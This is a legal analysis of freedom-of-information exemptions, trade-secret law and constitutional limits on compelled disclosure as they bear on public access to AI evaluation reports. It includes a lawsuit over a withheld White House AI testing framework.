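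In Britain, the Information Commissioner interprets the test in section 24 as whether secrecy is reasonably necessary. The leading early case shows how far a tribunal will defer to a department. Norman Baker, a member of Parliament, asked how many other MPs had been under surveillance, and the Cabinet Office refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Information Tribunal upheld the refusal in 2007.

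In 2021, the Upper Tribunal gave British departments a further advantage by allowing them to cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives without revealing which one applies. Only section 24 has an override, so a requester who cannot tell which section applies has little basis for a challenge.

Ministerial certificates are even harder to challenge, because the tribunal asks only whether the minister had reasonable grounds for signing. But Baker had won a challenge to one in 2001, when he wanted to know whether MI5, the domestic security service, kept a file on him. The Home Secretary had signed a certificate under the Data Protection Act, which has a similar procedure to section 24. It let MI5 refuse to confirm or deny that it held a file in every case, without considering whether an answer would do harm. The tribunal quashed it as too broad. A blanket certificate for all government testing of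 AI models might be vulnerable for the same reason, while one written for a single report would probably survive.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

American courts may soon have to apply these rules to AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive early access to those models. "Trusted partners", outside organisations selected under the framework, would also get access before general release.

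The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that companies may feel obliged to take part because declining could bring national security scrutiny. They had reason to worry, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. The directive led to the worldwide suspension of two models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

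The order also called for a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and fix software vulnerabilities. A text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* assigned the job to the Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July but did not say which companies had joined or on what terms.

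The framework was complete by early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that more companies, including Meta and Nvidia, attended a White House meeting on the framework and agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. An unnamed official acknowledged to Axios that the material was unclassified but said this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it.

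On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested records, but not the classified benchmark, from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), only ONCD addressed the substance of the request within three weeks, and it said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests, which makes that explanation plausible. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to give the agencies until the end of the month to release the records or justify withholding them.

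OSTP quickly made a first release of 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages revealed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials. On 15 September the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

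On 30 October ONCD refused to release anything more, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the Vaughn index that came with it. They covered all four bodies and listed 30 records, every one withheld in full:

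| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index listed nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms. It also seems inconsistent with the September release, which had 132 pages, while the index accounts for only 60. Most likely, OSTP was answering the original, broader request in September, and the index covers only records that fit the narrower one.

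### Testing the government's grounds

The letter's justification for Exemption 1 is that disclosure would cause "grave damage to national security". Executive Order 13526 uses "serious damage" for secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret, so the letter's phrase leaves the level of classification unclear. The official's concession in August does not settle the matter, because an anonymous remark to a reporter is weak evidence in court and ONCD could have classified the framework after receiving the request. A judge would need to know who classified it and when, and whether the company staff who saw it had security clearances. If they did not, ONCD would struggle to explain why the same text is too dangerous to release to the public.

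For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats by protecting them from liability and their information from disclosure. The act plausibly qualifies, since it cites the exemption and requires agencies to withhold the information it covers. But courts may not have tested it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), a July list of statutes that courts have accepted, has no entry for title 6 of the US Code, which contains the act.

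It is more doubtful whether the act covers these records. Its secrecy clause protects two kinds of information that others share with the government: "cyber threat indicators", which describe a threat, such as a software flaw or a method of attack, and "defensive measures", which are techniques for countering one. Officials wrote the framework themselves rather than receiving it from others, and a list of approved customers describes neither a threat nor a defence. The government could reply that parts of the framework set out security measures that companies proposed, but that would justify withholding only those parts.

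The act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed a stopgap bill that would extend them to 11 December, but the House version left the extension out. The deadline matters a great deal to GOLD EAGLE, because companies may stop sharing vulnerabilities if they lose their legal protection. It matters much less to the lawsuit, because the act continues to protect information that companies shared before a lapse, and every record on the index dates from before 30 September.

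Exemption 5 covers privileged documents, and ONCD invoked three privileges under it. One protects deliberation before a decision, so it is a strong basis for withholding a draft executive order but a weak one for withholding a finished framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege. But the presidential communications privilege can cover final documents as well as drafts if they reflect the president's own decision-making.

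Protect Democracy can cite a useful precedent against the presidential communications privilege. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal trial judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, which officials had distributed widely as policy, and warned against governing by "secret law". The framework has circulated even more widely than that directive, reaching private companies.

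The third privilege protects legal advice. The May draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so the government probably has a good claim to withhold it. But ONCD presented this draft as the record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still has no explanation of that authority.

ONCD withheld the trusted partners' names under Exemption 4, saying they derived from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The exemption protects only information from outside the government, but the government itself decided which customers to approve. Commercial secrecy law governs how confidential a customer list has to be. There is also a security argument for withholding the names, because organisations with early access to a model that can find unknown software flaws are obvious targets for foreign spies, who could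 use a published list to choose where to break in. That argument does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

The administration has also defended the secrecy outside court, citing national security and continuing changes to the document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objected to hiding the benchmarks as well, because the public then cannot judge their quality or relevance. Protect Democracy (2026) says that Jake Taylor, who set up the federal government's AI testing centre and is cited in one of its court declarations, believes that trusted, independent testing standards are worth any risk of disclosure to adversaries.

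In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged the president to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Chilson's distinction between the benchmark and the procedure seems right. An attacker or a rival developer might exploit the exact threshold, but would gain little from knowing how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result. The document is still changing, but that is a weak reason for secrecy because officials could publish each version with its date.

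As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions. Normally the government would next file sworn statements and ask for judgment without a trial. The precedents on Exemption 1 favour the government if those statements are specific. Protect Democracy's best chance of getting at least part of the seven-page framework may be to persuade the judge to read it, which would take only a few minutes.

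### Which refusals reach a judge

Court rulings are good evidence of what an agency has to prove, because officials write their refusals with those rulings in mind. But the rulings don't reliably show how often secrecy is justified. If an agency releases a document as soon as someone sues, the case usually ends without a ruling on the exemption, so published decisions leave out many of requesters' easiest victories. They also leave out bad refusals that nobody challenged. Protect Democracy had its own lawyers and an outside law firm to bring its case. Izuzquiza and Semsrott, who lost to Frontex, had to pay more than €10,000 towards the agency's legal costs, which would deter most people from suing.

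The leading cases concern spies, drones, ships and explosives. None involved the results of an AI evaluation, and even Protect Democracy is asking for a testing programme's rules, not its findings. A judge might treat a table of model scores like the intelligence records in *Larson* and defer to the agency. But developers already publish similar scores for their own models, and a requester could cite those scores as the contrary evidence that plaintiffs in security cases usually lack.

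## Court cases on trade secrets and commercial confidentiality

A developer's own publications matter even more when an agency withholds a document for commercial reasons. Since 2019, American judges have looked mainly at whether the company keeps the information private. Before that, they looked at whether releasing it would help a competitor. EU judges still require a risk of commercial harm, but they have found such a risk even in releasing an assessment of the ethical risks of an AI lie detector.

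### How the American exemption widened

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial or financial information as well as trade secrets, but Congress never defined "confidential". In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group requested the financial records of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that such information was confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain similar information in the future. In 1992 the court made it easier for agencies to withhold information that companies hand over voluntarily, by allowing them to do so if the company did not normally make it public.

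The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the federal food stamp programme. The newspaper won in the lower courts, and a grocers' trade association appealed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the majority consulted 1960s dictionaries and found that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret". It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

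Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues agreed that *National Parks* had demanded too much, but they would still have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment. Breyer objected that FOIA exists partly to examine dealings between government and business, and that the two should not be able to defeat it whenever both prefer secrecy. Fenster, in *Opinion analysis*, notes that the majority considered only the text, while the dissent relied on the act's purpose of broad disclosure. Legislators who want a harm test should therefore write one into the exemption, because judges who consider only the text will not infer it.

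### An evaluation score under the old and new tests

Suppose a developer sends a federal agency its model's score on a virology test, 0.58, and a researcher asks for it. Under *National Parks*, the agency could have withheld the score by showing that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. A rival could not use the score to build anything, so the most likely harm is that alarmed customers would leave. But the D.C. Circuit had said in a 1983 case about medical devices that the harm must come from competitors using the information, not from bad publicity. The agency could also have argued that developers would stop sending scores, which is plausible if they send them voluntarily but much less plausible if the law requires them to.

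Under *Argus Leader*, the agency only needs to show that the developer keeps the score private and, perhaps, that the agency promised to do the same. If the developer left the score out of its system card and sent it under a confidentiality agreement, the score is confidential even if no rival could use it. The test depends on the developer's own practice, so developers that publish less get more protection, and the researcher gains little by showing that other developers publish similar scores.

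Legislators can counter confidentiality claims by requiring developers to publish evaluation results, since a developer cannot claim to keep private what it has to publish. An agency could also announce in advance that it will release the scores it receives. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the lack of an assurance of confidentiality would by itself defeat the exemption.

Congress had already added a harm requirement, the foreseeable-harm rule, elsewhere in the act in 2016. It did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had filed its request in 2011. The rule's effect on Exemption 4 depends on which interest the exemption protects. If that interest is privacy itself, every release harms it and the rule adds nothing. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a muscular dystrophy drug, a federal appeals court in New York held that the agency must foresee harm to the company's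 commercial or financial interests. The agency still won because it had explained how competitors could use the data.

| The score of 0.58 | *National Parks* | *Argus Leader* alone | *Argus Leader* with the 2016 rule, as in *Seife* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires the developer to send it, and the developer keeps it private | Probably public | Secret if the agency promised privacy; otherwise unsettled | Secret only if the agency can also explain the commercial harm |
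| The developer sends it voluntarily and keeps it private | Secret, after the 1992 ruling | Same as above | Same as above |
| The developer has published it | Public | Public | Public |

The 2016 rule might still do little for the researcher. Lost customers could count as commercial harm under *Seife*, even though they did not under *National Parks*. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. If that act "prohibits" disclosure within the meaning of the 2016 rule, an agency could also withhold the information the act covers without having to foresee any harm.

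### Which information counts as commercial

An agency must also show that the information is commercial. The Labor Department lost a case on this point in July 2025. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, had requested reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, race and sex. The department released the reports of contractors that did not object, and withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that did.

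In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The department argued that the staff numbers in contractors' reports reveal how much a company can sell. One contractor, Allied Universal, sells hours of security guards' time, so a competitor could estimate its output from the number of guards. The court found the connection too indirect, since output also depends on schedules and other facts missing from the reports.

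The trial judge had ordered release because the information lacked commercial value. The appeals court reached the same result but rejected that reasoning, because the text of Exemption 4 does not require commercial value or competitive harm. It therefore did not need to decide how the 2016 rule applies to Exemption 4, or whether that rule incorporates the Trade Secrets Act. The department never asked for a rehearing and let the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass, and the order has taken effect, according to NT Lakis.

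The ruling would help a requester with some parts of an evaluation report more than others. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lists product health and safety records among its examples of commercial information, so a safety score for a model on sale probably qualifies. The number of testers and the days they spent testing look more like the workforce data. If the developer uses the model only internally, a requester could argue that the score doesn't describe an exchange. The court also treats sales forecasts as commercial, so the developer might reply that it plans to sell the model later.

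In the lawsuit over the White House framework, these rules help the government withhold the trusted partners' names, because the Ninth Circuit's examples include customer lists and developers probably keep theirs private. The better argument for release is still that the government itself chose the partners. For the same reason, a score that government testers produced has a weaker claim to protection than one a developer submitted, unless releasing it would reveal other information from the developer.

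### The AI lie detector

*Breyer v REA* tested the EU's exemption for commercial interests and its public-interest override. The case concerned iBorderCtrl, a research project on automated border checks. Part of the system was meant to detect lies from travellers' facial micro-expressions while they answered questions. The EU gave the project €4.5 million, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU*. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later joined the European Parliament, requested the project's documents in November 2018. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant, released one document in full and part of another. It withheld many others to protect the consortium developing the system.

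In December 2021 the General Court partly annulled the refusal because REA had failed to deal with the part of the request about the project's authorisation and had withheld text that the exemption did not cover. According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, this text concerned general questions that would arise whatever the system's design. The agency could withhold the technical solutions under consideration and assessments of the project's own legal and ethical implications. EU Reporter (2021) says that REA had to release the general evaluation of "automated deception detection", but the examination of iBorderCtrl's own risks, such as stigmatisation and false positives, stayed secret.

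The distinction is a problem for anyone seeking an AI evaluation. The public could learn the reviewers' views on lie detectors in general, but not on the one the EU had paid for. An evaluation is useful because it describes a particular model, and a developer could cite *Breyer* to keep that description secret. Secrecy makes sense for technical solutions, which a competitor could copy. It makes less sense for the risk that the detector might wrongly accuse honest travellers, since a competitor would probably gain little from knowing about it.

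The consortium had marked its documents confidential, and the research programme's rules required REA to respect this. The General Court treated the label as a sign that the contents were sensitive, but still required REA to examine each document. American law gives more weight to a company's decision to keep something private, as does the general presumption that the Commission has applied to online platforms' risk reports.

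On appeal, Patrick Breyer accepted that the exemption covered the remaining text but argued that the public interest should override it. According to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, he cited the project's public funding, the scientific and political interest in it, doubts about whether the technology worked, and the technology's likely effect on fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. It accepted that public funding can create a genuine interest in disclosure, but found this too general to outweigh the consortium's interests. It also rejected the argument based on scientific and media interest, because the programme's rules already provided for publication of the results.

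The Court found two mistakes in the General Court's judgment, although neither changed the outcome. The General Court had said that EU bodies and governments could obtain some of the information, but they would have to keep it confidential, so their access did not satisfy the public's interest. It had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights, which does not prove that the consortium respected them. Both points would help someone who asks the AI Office for an evaluation report, because the Commission could not defend a refusal by saying that its officials have read the report or that the developer has a legal duty to manage the risks.

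ARTICLE 19 objected that publishing only the results delays public debate until the research is over. Patrick Breyer is more positive in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. He says that the judgment limits secrecy to the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, and that results are not automatically trade secrets. He had an interest in presenting the case as a partial victory, but ARTICLE 19 draws the same principles from it. If they are right, the results of an AI evaluation are more likely to be released than its methods.

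### Vaccine data and the companies' case

In *SD v EMA* (November 2025), the General Court allowed the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to keep some test results secret. The European Commission had authorised BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020 on condition that the company supply more data on the active substance and the finished product. A member of the public asked the EMA for documents about that condition. The agency identified three and released them with redactions. It later reduced the redactions but still withheld numerical test results and test parameters.

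The judges read the full documents and accepted that a competitor with similar technology could use the figures to save time and money. The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its summary that EMA did not have to quantify the harm, as long as the risk was reasonably foreseeable. The requester had to show an overriding public interest in disclosing these figures, and EMA had no duty to look for one itself. He had not explained why the conclusions and the large amount of data already released were insufficient.

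During the case, he found similar information online. EMA then admitted that it had already released part of the redacted data to someone else, and corrected its decision. The mistake suggests that even an experienced agency can redact too much. Chambers calls the company's victory rare, since earlier medicines cases had mostly favoured disclosure, and reports that an appeal is pending.

BioNTech's vaccine figures were detailed enough to save a competitor some of the research, while an evaluation score of 0.58 would not help anyone build a model. A developer could still compare the two, since both are numerical results of tests on a product. The comparison is stronger for test settings, because the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full abilities can take a lot of work to find, and a rival could copy them quickly.

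The companies' main argument is that a trade secret permanently loses its value once competitors have read it. A court can still release a document that an agency wrongly withheld, but it cannot undo a wrongful release. Companies also have less reason to pay for research if rivals can get it with a records request. In AI, publishing test questions can ruin the test, because a model trained on them may score well without being more capable.

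Companies may also share less with the government if they expect it to publish what they send. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority in *Argus Leader* that assurances of privacy can persuade companies to cooperate with federal programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) also said the ruling might make some companies more willing to supply data. However, the majority only presumed that the government had promised shops privacy to get them to take part in the food stamp programme.

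The argument is strongest for voluntary schemes such as the White House framework, because developers can leave them. Neither argument does much to justify hiding an overall score that competitors cannot use. Companies also argue that compulsory disclosure takes their property or forces them to speak. Those are constitutional claims against the duty to disclose itself, whatever exemptions it contains.

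### Source code and credit scores

Spain's Supreme Court has ordered the release of a program's source code, which organisations usually guard more closely than test results. The program, BOSCO, decides whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. An electricity company enters the applicant's details and receives a yes or no, usually without reasons. Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, said it had found errors, including in decisions about widows, and asked for the code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to the program's technical specification and test results, but not to its code. Two lower courts upheld the refusal, citing intellectual property and the danger that hackers would find weaknesses.

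The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) overturned those decisions in September 2025. Article 14.2 of Spain's transparency law allows an exemption only if it is justified and proportionate in the particular case, considering any stronger interest in access. The judges found that the lower court had not weighed these interests. The state's security experts had warned that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. The judges replied that a risk common to every program was not enough, since accepting it would turn the security exemption into an absolute ban on releasing code. They added that outside scrutiny can help the government find and fix weaknesses early.

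On intellectual property, the judges noted that the state owned BOSCO and had created it for a public task, so the usual reason for copyright, rewarding investment, had little force. They also gave weight to the lack of any independent authority checking such programs. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (*Eunomía*, 2026) welcomes the ruling for rejecting the traditional excuses for secrecy. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, sees it as an important precedent but argues that the court got a basic fact about access to the code wrong.

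BOSCO would be a weaker precedent against a frontier developer, which invests its own money and competes in a market. The Supreme Court also suggested that the state could protect its rights by imposing conditions on Civio, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality. Civio could then check the program, but the public still would not see it. The ruling is more useful against general warnings about security, such as a claim that attackers could learn something from any AI evaluation.

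In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a private company's secrets. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the information the company gave her suggested, if anything, that she was creditworthy. According to the judgment, which BAILII reproduces, she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. A copy of the algorithm would not have been enough, because she could not have understood it.

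If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decides how much the person receives. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that a threat to a trade secret does not in principle exclude the right of access, and that an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases was unlawful. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes over when and how companies must consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities.

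The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* belongs only to the person affected by an automated decision, so a journalist could not use it to obtain an AI evaluation. But legislators could copy the procedure. The American state laws leave redactions to the developer, whereas a rule based on *Dun & Bradstreet* would make the developer submit disputed passages to an official who could restore them. This would also ease the burden that *SD v EMA* puts on requesters, who have to guess the importance of passages they cannot see, because the official could read them.

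### How the wording affected the results

Small differences in wording explain many of these results. The *Argus Leader* lost because Exemption 4 does not mention harm, though a stricter harm test might not have changed the result, because the majority accepted that release would probably cost the shops some money. The Center for Investigative Reporting won because the same exemption covers only "commercial or financial" information. If it had covered "confidential business information", a phrase used in the confidentiality article of the EU's AI Act, the Labor Department could probably have withheld the workforce reports.

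EU and Spanish law both allow a strong public interest to defeat an exemption, but they differ in which side bears the burden of proof. In *Breyer* and *SD v EMA*, the requesters had to prove a specific overriding interest, and both failed. In the Spanish case, the government had to show that secrecy was proportionate, and a general warning was not enough. The public interest was not obviously greater in the Spanish case, which concerned an electricity discount, than in *Breyer*, which concerned a lie detector at the border.

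The outcomes also depended on who was judging. Spain's transparency council and two courts had refused Civio under Article 14.2, the same provision the Supreme Court used to rule in Civio's favour. By 2024 the council had changed its own position on algorithms. In the United States, three of the nine justices found a harm requirement in the word "confidential". Legislators can leave less to interpretation by listing what commercial secrecy never covers, such as overall scores, danger thresholds and the number of days that testers had. A developer that wanted to withhold its 0.58 figure would then have to challenge the statute itself.

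## Constitutional challenges by companies to compulsory publication

In the United States, a company can challenge a publication duty on two main constitutional grounds. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a company can argue that forced publication takes its property by destroying a trade secret. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and judges treat forcing someone to speak much like forcing them to stay silent. If either argument succeeds, it doesn't matter how narrowly legislators drafted the exemptions.

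### Disclosure as a taking of property

The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides for sale. In 1978 Congress let the agency disclose most such data, even if that revealed trade secrets, and Monsanto sued.

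The justices first held that a trade secret counts as property if state law treats it as property. They then asked whether disclosure would upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep the data secret. The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

| Date of submission | What the pesticide law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
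| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep designated trade secrets confidential | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides. For the earliest period, the justices held that neither the law's silence nor the Trade Secrets Act amounted to a promise of secrecy. Even for the middle period, they refused to block disclosure because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards.

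A new law on AI evaluations would therefore be safest if it covered only reports that developers submit after it passes. If it also required publication of reports that a federal agency had accepted under a promise of confidentiality, the developers could seek compensation, though they would still have to show that the reports contained trade secrets.

In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts disclosure law that also gave companies notice. The law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand by relative amount, according to the First Circuit's decision in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly*. *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco* explains that the lists would become public records if the health department found a reasonable scientific basis for thinking disclosure could reduce health risks and if the attorney general advised that disclosure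 would not be an unconstitutional taking.

The three judges each wrote an opinion, and two voted to block the law. Tobacco Control Laws, a database of tobacco litigation, summarises their main reasons. Massachusetts had given the companies no substantial benefit in exchange for their secrets, and it could not require them to give up those secrets in order to sell a legal product. The law was also poorly tailored to protecting health, and its speculative benefits did not justify the companies' losses. The judges disagreed about how to read *Monsanto*. According to Holland & Knight (2004), the lead opinion and the dissent agreed on a three-part test but reached opposite results. Judge Selya, who cast the deciding vote, objected in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* that *Monsanto* had rested almost entirely on the owner's expectations.

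The lack of a benefit only partly explains why the two cases came out differently. Monsanto received a registration and, for new ingredients, ten years in which the EPA could not use its data to assess a rival's product without Monsanto's permission. But the registration was mostly permission to sell, which Massachusetts also offered. The type of information seems at least as important. Monsanto's data described the safety of its products, and the 1978 law still gave extra protection to manufacturing processes, whereas Massachusetts wanted something close to the recipe. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court similarly described *Monsanto* as a case about making sellers of hazardous substances disclose information about the hazards.

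An evaluation score for a model that can help make weapons resembles Monsanto's safety data, while the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full abilities are closer to the cigarette recipe. A law that required companies to publish both would be easier to challenge than one that required only the score.

A more recent ruling favours the states. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information for certain drugs, and lets officials publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), which has an interest in making the ruling sound sweeping, complained in a petition to the Supreme Court that under this reasoning a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim. inversecondemnation, a property law blog, points out that PhRMA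 had challenged the law as a whole, before Oregon had disclosed any trade secrets. A company whose secret the state had published might have a better case.

California, New York and Illinois largely avoid the risk of a takings claim by letting frontier developers redact their trade secrets. Narrowing that permission would increase the risk, though by less if legislators removed it only for information that rivals can't use.

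### Disclosure as compelled speech

Judges apply one of three tests to a law that compels speech. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under this test, a state can compel a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial state interest without going much further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies. The state must then use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test.

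California lost *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) in the Ninth Circuit because the judges applied strict scrutiny. The state's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and three other categories of content, and how often they acted on it. The trial judge had applied the more lenient *Zauderer* test, reasoning that a company only had to describe policies it already had. The appeals court disagreed because the reports did not advertise anything or set out the terms of a sale, and a company that says what it counts as misinformation is giving an opinion on a political question. California called the law a transparency measure, but the judges said the relevant question was what it made companies disclose.

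The judges thought the state could inform users less intrusively, for example by asking companies whether they moderated a category of content but not how they defined it. They did not rule on the duties to report the terms of service and describe how companies enforce them. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, sees a conflict between the ruling and signals from the Supreme Court that all compelled corporate speech counts as commercial. If the justices confirm that view, *Zauderer* could cover many more disclosure laws.

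A month earlier, the same court had blocked the risk-assessment requirement in a California law. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the law as forcing platforms to report on the risk that their design would expose children to harmful but lawful content. Compulsory risk assessments are also central to the frontier AI laws, but for different harms. A developer can report whether its model helps people develop a pathogen without judging which lawful speech is harmful.

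The most important ruling for AI evaluations came on 9 November 2026, in a challenge by business groups to two Californian climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges let the state require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data. But the judges found that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment. One was to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties. The other, under SB 261, was to report climate-related financial risk. This required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage and to say how they should respond, which the judges considered a subjective judgment on a politically contested subject.

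| Information the law required | Ruling | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform's definitions of hate speech and other content | *X Corp.*, 2024 | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| Price information about particular drugs | *Stolfi*, 2025 | Intermediate | Upheld |
| A company's own emissions and those from its purchased energy | Climate ruling, 2026 | Intermediate | In force while the case continues |
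| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Climate ruling, 2026 | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| Predictions of climate-related financial risk | Climate ruling, 2026 | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |

An evaluation score looks most like a report of a company's own emissions, since it is a past measurement of the company's own product. The summaries of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires are more open to constitutional challenge, because a developer has to predict what malicious people might do with a model and judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The developer could argue that such a summary is as subjective as a climate-risk report.

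California could reply that the assessment concerns a particular product and supports a decision to release it, whereas a climate-risk report covers a company's whole business. That would be a good argument for intermediate scrutiny. The state would have more trouble under strict scrutiny, because the judges suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to SB 261. Frontier developers already publish risk assessments voluntarily, so the legislature's finding that not all of them do so adequately or consistently would be important evidence. The state also lost one argument in the climate case because it had not shown that companies were routinely misleading the public. Legislators could strengthen the state's case by collecting specific examples of missing or unusable evaluation results before they pass a law.

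These decisions bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has used both arguments against another California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). It has no trade-secret exemption. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that AB 2013 discriminates against its views and is too vague for a developer to know how much to disclose.

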